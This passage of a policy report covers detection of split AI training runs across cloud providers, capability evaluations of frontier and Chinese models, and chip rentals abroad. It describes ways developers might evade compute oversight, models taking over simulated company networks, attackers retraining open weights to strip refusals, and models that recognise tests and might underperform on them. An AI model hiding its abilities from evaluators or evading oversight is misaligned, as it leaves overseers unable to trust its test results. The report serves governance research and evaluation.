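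Dividing a run doesn't usually change the developer's legal duties. The EU and California count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place. But dividing a run makes the developer's figure harder for outsiders to check, because each provider has records of only its own part. If four accounts each use 3 × 10^25 operations, none reaches a per-account threshold of 10^26, although the model may have taken 1.2 × 10^26.

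The comparison with banks is limited because three deposits of $9,000 always total $27,000, while three training runs produce one large model only if they contribute to the same weights. Adding up the computing used by a customer's jobs shows how large a model the customer could have trained, but someone still has to find out whether the jobs were part of the same training run.

### Five assumptions and a deadline

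The most detailed proposal for detecting divided runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They ran no experiments. They argue that detection would probably work if five assumptions hold:

1. Few capable providers: fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Usable metrics: these companies can record the size and length of each job, the traffic between its servers and the data entering or leaving the cluster, all without reading the customer's code.
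3. Identity checks: each company knows which customer is running which job.
4. Shared reports: the companies report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, possibly using code numbers instead of names.
5. A developer in a hurry: the customer wants to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

Seferis and Fist also base their test of success on the last assumption. They think it is infeasible to stop a determined developer from ever training a frontier model. They would call the method "effectively safe" if it forced such a developer to take at least three years, because by then more advanced models would exist and regulators would have had time to react.

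### Sorting the individual jobs

The method first sorts each job into one of three groups. If the customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts the declaration. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with set limits: the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all of them as something else.

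Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for this step when the legal threshold is 10^26. The limit has to be much lower than the threshold because jobs that look unimportant separately can add up to a large run, but a lower limit also covers many more customers. Seferis and Fist count theoretical operations, meaning what the chips could do at peak speed. A customer renting H100s at $2 an hour each reaches 10^24 after spending about $560,000.

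The limit on operations per second follows from the three-year deadline:

10^26 operations ÷ 9.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

About 1,060 H100s running at peak speed would reach this rate. A developer that always stayed below it would need at least three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

This limit seems too strict as the paper states it, because a customer that exceeds the rate can face inspection even if its total computation is small. Renting 1,100 H100s for a day would be enough, which costs about $53,000 and provides less than a thousandth of the operations needed to reach the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections on the grounds that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but far more can afford to rent 1,100 chips for a day. A regulator would probably have to set a minimum total as well.

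### Adding the jobs together

The next step examines every period in which one customer's possible training jobs ran. For consecutive jobs, it adds up the operations and divides by the time they took. It treats simultaneous jobs as one only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It then combines both kinds and marks the customer for inspection if any combination exceeds the legal threshold or the rate limit.

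Suppose that Lindqvist AI, the invented Swedish developer, rents its 30,000 H100s from four providers instead of one, again for 100 days:

| Provider | Chips | Estimated operations at 40% utilisation | Upper limit at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| B | 8,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| C | 7,000 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| D | 6,000 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
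| All four | 30,000 | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

None of the four providers could find a run above 10^26 operations in its own records, even if it assumed every chip worked at peak speed. A central body that received all four reports would find one straight away. The total would be the same if Lindqvist used all 30,000 chips for 25 days with each provider in turn.

Each provider would already have flagged Lindqvist for exceeding the rate limit, since even 6,000 chips are far above it. But each would also have flagged many smaller customers. The inspectors can use the pooled total to decide which customers to look at first.

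The data exchanged between the clusters can show whether the four jobs belong together. In ordinary training, a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, exchanges 800 gigabytes of gradients per step, or 800 petabytes over a million steps. Seferis and Fist would set the limit a few orders of magnitude below such a total. Even a thousandth of that total, 800 terabytes, would stand out, because a training run normally exchanges almost nothing with the outside world. They also expect the exchanges to occur at regular intervals.

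No such check exists for jobs that follow one another. A company that trains five unrelated models in a year, each with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, would have a total of 1.25 × 10^26 and face an inspection. The inspectors would then have to establish whether each job started from the weights the previous one produced, which they can't determine from usage figures.

### When an assumption fails

Seferis and Fist say the exact number of capable providers doesn't matter. That seems right as long as all of them report. If provider D stays outside the arrangement, Lindqvist's estimated total falls to 8.3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The upper limit is still 2.1 × 10^26, so the central body would do better to collect both figures, although the higher one will produce more false alarms.

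The market also extends beyond the best-known American companies. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A B200 is roughly twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so these chips together have about as much computing power as Lindqvist's whole cluster. A reporting arrangement limited to American providers would not cover this deal.

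The assumption about metrics is more contested. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence against compute structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise training as other work, because it relies on each provider to classify its own jobs. Seferis and Fist had already argued that a disguise can only add activity and can't reduce the operations, rate or link speed that the training needs, so the job will still exceed the limits.

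Both are partly right. The sorting step measures size and speed, so it should flag a large job even if a classifier would mistake it for inference. But it would also flag a large inference service. If inspectors can't tell the two apart, they will have a long list of large customers and little idea which are training models. Classifier accuracy therefore matters more for checking the customers on the list than for drawing it up.

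Poor identity checks would be a bigger problem. Under this method, the central body examines one customer at a time, so if the providers record Lindqvist as four unrelated companies, it will see four small totals instead of one large one. Code numbers cause the same problem unless every provider uses the same number for the same customer. The records of beneficial owners that BIS proposed in January 2024 would help link the accounts. The central body could also look for heavy data exchange between different customers' clusters, which is not part of Seferis and Fist's method.

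Without shared reports, each provider can run the method only on its own records and will miss any run that is large only when its use of all providers is added together. Seferis and Fist regard this as more a political problem than a technical one, since the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure and perhaps set up an international body. They suggest that providers might exchange information voluntarily in the meantime. That could be awkward, because the providers compete for the same customers and some of them build rival models. A public body would be a more natural recipient. It would mostly need usage figures, which Lu considers the safest kind of information for the US government to demand. However, with the limit at 10^24, it would hold figures on many companies that will never train a frontier model.

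BIS's January proposal would have sent providers' reports to a single office, but the office could have added up only the reports it received. With a threshold of 10^26 for each report, none of Lindqvist's four providers would clearly have had to file one.

The assumption that developers are in a hurry is reasonable for companies competing to have the best model, but a government or a group in less of a hurry might accept a three-year delay. That delay protects the public much more if the danger is someone secretly overtaking the leading developers than if it is biological weapons, for which an older model may be enough.

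Better training methods also shorten the delay. Seferis and Fist cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that pace, a developer that started a year later and trained at exactly the rate limit could reach the same ability in one year instead of three, well within the 18 months they treat as the longest a developer would accept. To keep the delay at three years, regulators would have to lower the limit from about 1,060 H100s to about 350 after one year and 120 after two. Seferis and Fist say experts should review the limits regularly, but by the second year the rate limit would apply to a great many ordinary businesses.

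### Why a provider might not look

Moon and colleagues at the research organisation RAND used game theory to study the same problem in June 2025. They found that duties based only on FLOP may leave providers unable to detect some training. Because game theory treats each participant's best choice as depending on what the others do, it can address whether providers will carry out the checks. Seferis and Fist assume that they will.

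A small invented game, which is not RAND's model, shows why this matters. The players are a developer and a provider. The developer can declare a training run or conceal it, and the provider can investigate or not. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | Provider investigates | Provider does not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer declares | Developer 0, provider −0.5 | Developer 0, provider 0 |
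| Developer conceals | Developer −150, provider −0.5 | Developer +30, provider −10 |

The developer gains $30 million from a run that stays secret and loses $150 million if the provider exposes it. An investigation costs the provider half a million, and a missed run costs it $10 million in fines. If the provider investigates a share q of its customers, concealment stops being profitable when

30 × (1 − q) = 150 × q

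which gives q = 1/6. The provider, for its part, will find investigations worthwhile only if it expects at least 5% of customers to conceal something, because 5% of $10 million is the cost of one investigation.

Now suppose the law makes a provider responsible only for accounts above 10^26 operations. If the developer divides the run among providers, each one holds an account below the threshold and faces no fine for missing the run. The −10 in the table becomes zero, so the provider saves half a million by never investigating. A developer who knows this will conceal the run, and can do so without breaking through any technical defence.

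Deterrence also depends on how often investigations expose concealed runs. If they exposed only half, the provider would need to investigate a third of its customers. If they exposed fewer than one in six, even investigating every customer would not deter the developer.

RAND's finding doesn't contradict Seferis and Fist's conclusion, because the two studies assume different things. RAND warns about duties that rest on FLOP alone. Seferis and Fist assume that providers also have several other measurements, verified identities and one another's reports, and that everyone uses them. They would presumably agree that a provider counting operations in its own accounts will miss some runs, since their method is meant to solve that problem. A law could reduce the difference between the two sets of assumptions by requiring providers to file reports from 10^24 operations upwards and penalising those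 that don't. Providers would then have a reason to act before anyone knew whether a larger run existed.

### Training across several sites

Dividing a run among sites is not in itself a sign of bad intentions. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models. It recommends making it easier to connect AI data centres to the main fibre networks and having the European AI Office monitor trends in distributed training. An inspector who finds clusters exchanging gradients may therefore have found an ordinary, fully reported project.

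*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) urges policymakers to distinguish distributed training, which takes place on several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community of participants contributes the machines. Reports from cloud companies are better suited to distributed training, where there are large customers to report on.

Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if the parts of a frontier run needed to exchange almost no data. They cite experiments in which training with far less communication worked for models of up to a billion parameters, but doubt that it would work at the frontier. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) takes the possibility more seriously and concludes that recent advances could allow frontier-scale training without one large data centre. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team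 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

Rahman recommends countermeasures that don't depend on finding one big building:

- protecting and encouraging whistleblowers;
- tracking chips, so that officials know who holds them;
- forensic accounting, which follows the money spent on an operation;
- thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

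Forensic accounting seems especially promising for rented chips. Lindqvist's bills total about $150 million however it divides the order, and some company or investor has to pay them.

An earlier post by the same MIRI team, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), adds inspections to the list and concludes that a secret operation would very likely be discovered. But it assumes an international agreement under which states register and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a rental market without such a register.

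### Limits on network speed

Another possibility is to restrict what a cluster can do by capping the traffic between its servers. This would hamper training but not inference, because copies of a model can answer users' questions without communicating with one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested such a cap. On two servers with four GPUs in total, training produced an average of about one gigabyte of traffic per second, compared with about ten kilobytes for inference.

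They propose a cap of one megabyte per second for a set-up like theirs. At that speed, sharing the 800 gigabytes of gradients from a single step of Lindqvist's run would take more than nine days. Generating text, images and video stayed below the cap, although images came fairly close, at about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so a working system would need to allow for loading.

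Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the mechanism is straightforward to set up and resists basic attempts to evade it, including one established method of training with little communication. They also acknowledge that it has several major downsides and that the prototype lacks realism. Two servers joined by ordinary Ethernet differ greatly from a frontier cluster, and better methods of distributed training could narrow the gap on which the cap depends.

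A customer that openly trains a large model needs the fast network, so a cap can't help measure its run. A cap could still make pooled reports more useful if providers sold capped servers for inference only and left them out of the totals. This would remove many of the large inference services that Seferis and Fist's limits would otherwise flag.

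## Judging whether a model has capabilities of concern

Usage figures pooled from several providers can show that Lindqvist AI, the invented Swedish developer, is training something large, but not whether the model will be dangerous. An evaluator can look into that before, during or after training, and needs different things each time:

| Moment | What the evaluator works from | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
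| Before training | The planned computation, the kind of data and the results of smaller models | The developer; the provider can estimate the computation |
| During training | A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights so far) and the software to run it | The developer; the provider may store the files |
| After training | The finished model, preferably with its safeguards switched off | The developer, or anyone once the weights are public |

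The evidence about a model's capabilities improves as training goes on, but by the end the developer has paid for the training and may be about to release the model.

### Forecasts before training

Developers can forecast a model's loss, its error in predicting text, quite well. They train a series of small models, plot the loss against the computation used and extend the curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Lindqvist could do the same with the small experiments it ran between March and June. The provider hosted those experiments but doesn't know their results, so it would have to forecast from computation alone.

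It is much harder to get from the loss to a dangerous skill. Part of the difficulty is that serious attacks take many steps. As a simplification, suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance p of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is

p^32

which is 3% if p is 90%, 19% if p is 95% and 52% if p is 98%. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 90% to 98% would look modest. Real models can often retry a failed step, so the jump may be less sharp, but a forecaster who looks only at short tasks could easily miss it.

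A reassuring forecast is a poor reason to skip later tests, because recent forecasts in this field have been unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision raised the implied growth in a year from about 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI also spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that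 two models had done so by 1 December.

### Tests of checkpoints

Developers already save checkpoints throughout a training run so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. An evaluator could test some of these checkpoints, which would address CSET's worry that a dangerous ability might appear only in the last round of training.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also solved a second network that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that later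 versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

Both checkpoints apparently came from late in the model's development, so the comparison doesn't show how well a half-trained model would do. A half-trained model is harder to judge because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and use tools after the main training run. A checkpoint from the middle of that run mostly continues the text it receives, so the evaluator would have to give it some quick extra training before testing it. Even then, a low score halfway through Lindqvist's 100 days wouldn't rule out a higher score at the end, because half the computation would remain.

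The tests are cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated network costs about $85 with a leading closed model, so ten attempts cost less than a thousandth of one per cent of Lindqvist's $150 million order. Access is the bigger obstacle. Lindqvist would be reluctant to give outsiders a copy of its weights, because they might leak it. It could run the checkpoint on its own rented servers and give the evaluator an account, but then the evaluator has to trust that Lindqvist hasn't substituted a weaker checkpoint. The signed hardware statements that Baker and colleagues describe could eventually let the evaluator verify this.

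### Why the provider can't run the tests itself

The provider may already have every checkpoint on its disks, and it certainly has the chips to run them. The weights of Lindqvist's model take up about 800 gigabytes, so two servers with eight H100s each could hold them.

But to run the model, the provider would need Lindqvist's code for combining the weights with an input, as well as the decryption key if Lindqvist encrypted the files. The provider's own policies normally bar it from accessing customers' files, and few developers would rent from a competitor that could try out their unfinished models. An American law that ordered providers to run such tests would also face the constitutional objections that Lu describes.

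The provider would also need skill. It would have to build simulated networks and find questions about weapons that are hard enough to be informative, which evaluators tend to keep secret. An inexperienced tester can easily get a low score from a capable model, and a provider that mistakenly cleared a dangerous model might do more harm than one that never tested it. The provider would be more useful in a supporting role, supplying the chips for the tests and, because it knows roughly when a training run will end, telling officials when to ask the developer for access.

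### Tests of models that anyone can download

These obstacles disappear once a developer publishes its weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, has used published weights to test several Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on two public tests.

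CAISI's cyber results since September 2025 include these:

| Chinese model, date of publication | Test | Score | US comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CTF-Archive | 32%, estimated from a subset | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CTF-Archive | 39% | GPT-5.5: 71% |
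| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32% | Top US models: 76% on average |

In Cybench and CTF-Archive, the model has to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

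Scores from different tests aren't comparable, and even the same test can give the same model different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in a joint British and American assessment two weeks later. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for its figure, so some of the difference may come from how the evaluators set up the test.

The choice of test can also change the ranking. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied on Cybench, but on another cyber test, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. In November 2026 an Israeli security company tested seven models in its own hacking system, on web applications it had built itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and beat all five closed American models, according to Infosecurity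 Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test covered a narrow kind of hacking and left out Anthropic's strongest models, but it shows that a general ranking can be wrong for a particular skill.

### How far behind

CAISI summarises its results as a delay in months. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it used nine benchmarks in five fields and put all the models on one scale. Each model has an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The chance that a model solves a task is

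1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

so 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI then looked for the American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

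DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a delay of only two months. CAISI's list included tests whose questions are not public, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. CAISI also fixed the list before it saw any results, which matters because it isn't a neutral party. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first of these studies in September 2025, quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI dominates. But CAISI is unlikely to have invented its 2026 finding that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

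An eight-month delay averaged over five fields is a poor measure of danger, since mathematics counts as much as cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, looked at cyber skills alone. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders.

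AISI summarizes this as a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. It considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them. The delay may have grown since. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, though that estimate is for general ability.

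### A route that opens only after release

The problem with using any of these tests for monitoring is timing. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. By then anyone could have copied them, and no one can recall the copies or force their owners to keep the safeguards. Before release, a Chinese model's weights are as far out of an American evaluator's reach as Lindqvist's.

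Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because Moonshot AI offered it as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it in between and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. K3 scored 32.2% on that test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never managed to run its own code on the victim's machine, which the leading models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. If the result had been more alarming, the institutes would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to hold back the weights, and neither has any authority over a Chinese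 company.

Testing the American models in the comparison did require help from developers. CAISI and AISI ran the closed models with the filters around them switched off, because a refusal is little evidence of whether a model could do a task. The public can't switch off these filters, so even testing a finished closed model depends on the developer.

These tests can still help defenders. A delay of four to seven months gives companies roughly that long to repair their systems before attackers can run today's best hacking models without safeguards. The tests may also help officials judge the next large run from the same developer, provided its methods haven't changed much.

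### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The test that appears most often in this work is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It works like this:

1. AISI builds a network of about 20 machines in four sections and plants weaknesses along a route of 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. A human expert would need about 20 hours.
2. It gives the model a foothold inside the network and tells it to attack.
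3. The model writes a command, a simple program runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next.
4. The attempt ends when the model has taken over the network or used 100 million tokens. AISI usually makes ten attempts and records how many steps the model completed in each.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to take over the whole network. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best had taken over the network in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and took over the network once, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

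Counting the steps a model completes is more informative than recording only success or failure, because it distinguishes a model that always gets stuck at step 11 from one that fails at step 31. But AISI says it can't tell from the step counts whether a model got stuck because it lacked one technical skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model could attack a well-run company. Nobody defends this network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and a way in is certain to exist because AISI put one there. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's single success only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a rival set of tests, similarly criticizes many other simulated attacks for using small networks and fixed routes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*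 (2026) proposes adding AI defenders and comparing how far the same attacker gets with and without them.

### The harder network

AISI responded with Zero Energy, the network it had expected to last as a test beyond 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted route and has much stronger security. The model starts on a machine with access to the network but has no login details. It has to obtain the stored form of the administrator's password for the company's research section.

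Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models studied how the protected systems worked, devised experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

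The result answers one objection to The Last Ones, since AISI had not laid out a path for the models to find. The absence of human defenders remains. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats:

- the network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an attack;
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation;
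- the network had no cloud services, although most real organisations rely on them;
- a mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.

The last of these matters most for interpreting the result, because the models skipped a stage that AISI had meant to test. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still called it a significant step up and told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. His reading seems fair, because many organisations have no security team watching at night, and an attacker who already has a stolen password starts with more access than these models did.

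### Novices in a biology laboratory

Test results are a weaker guide to harm in biology, because someone has to do the work by hand. AISI finds that leading models now far outperform experts with doctorates, who averaged 38% on its biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match a researcher's help in the laboratory. CAISI's published biology test is an even weaker measure of danger, because it records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but doesn't check whether the answers are right.

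Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this question, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants received a goal for each task but no other instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

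| | With AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though participants with AI got further in most procedures and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

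The trial is too small to prove that AI doesn't help novices. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval includes anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the models of 2025, a modest benefit is most likely, but a large one is hard to rule out.

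The trial also shows how poorly experts predict such effects. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated the novices and overestimated AI even more, although they could draw on the models' excellent results in written tests.

These results do not apply directly to December 2026, because the models are more than a year newer and people have had more practice with them. The participants were also novices, while a trained biologist might recognise a wrong answer and ask again. But the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks.

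### How tests miss what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation is probably the most common reason for a low score. For example, when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, the model's scores fell by 5% to 10%, even though the prompt contains little more than instructions for laying out the answer.

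The token budget matters more. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time, and runs them with a simple program. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. On the simulated networks, models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money could let them continue. AISI also says it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance in its July study, so it may have slightly overstated how far behind they are.

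Refusals can hide ability too. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got around this by trying a few more times. With open weights, an attacker can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses, or train it specifically on hacking or biology. CAISI did not test versions altered this way, so its scores for Z.ai's model describe the published version and are a minimum for what others could get it to do. New tools have a similar effect without changing the weights. Hong and colleagues mention an AI system built for biology that makes far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences than the general models their participants used.

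A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test records and records of ordinary use and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. This does not show that models hold back when they recognise a test. If one did, an evaluator could not tell from its low score alone whether it lacked the ability. An evaluator with the weights could check by retraining the model on the task and seeing whether its score rises sharply, which is another reason to want more than an account on the developer's server. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

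A high score is generally more informative than a low one. A model that takes over a simulated network can do at least that much under those conditions, while a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the budget, tools and amount of effort used in that test.

### What NIST asks of developers

The main American guidance on how developers should do this work is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, had required NIST to write such guidance. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

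The draft covers each stage from planning a model to its use. Before training, the developer should work out who might misuse the model and how, and estimate the model's abilities from those of comparable models. It should plan how to manage the risk, and protect the weights against theft in proportion to that risk. It should then measure the risk with tests that reflect what a real attacker could do, and release the model only once it has the risk under control. Afterwards it should watch for misuse and publish information about its methods and results. Lindqvist would therefore start its assessment well before 1 July, while it could still change its plans.

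The second draft also has separate advice on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. It recommends that developers consider marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Hong and colleagues' internet-only group serves the same purpose, since without it the measured effect of AI would have included everything that people could have learned from YouTube.

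The guidance is voluntary and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and NIST had not issued a final version when the institute became CAISI that June.

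## Chinese developers renting chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

American officials can't test a Chinese developer's model before its release, but they have some power over the chips that train it. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For several years, Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that requires a licence for large rentals of this kind.

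### Rentals that came to light

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account. The account let it use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which it could not have bought without an American licence. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Reuters found the deal in a public tender document, which did not describe the project. Amazon said it complied with American law, and renting the chips did not appear to break that law. The university can't have trained a large model for that money. At $2 an hour, $28,000 would have bought 14,000 hours on an H100, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is a five-thousandth of 10^26.

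A much larger rental took place in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Shanghai company INF Tech had gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Aivres, a server maker based in California, had sold the machines for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, whose customer was INF Tech. The arrangement also appeared lawful, provided INF Tech did no work on weapons or for Chinese military intelligence. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200 chips in Japan was several times larger.

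The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, are more serious. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, which had split off from a Chinese gaming business, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls. If Megaspeed only rented out chips in Southeast Asia, its business resembled Indosat's, but sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Nvidia said it had found no sign of that. A year later, the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch. The reported plan doesn't show that Megaspeed sent any chips to China.

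Journalists uncovered most of what the public knows about these rentals. No US rule required the companies renting out the chips to report their Chinese customers.

### Why renting abroad seemed lawful

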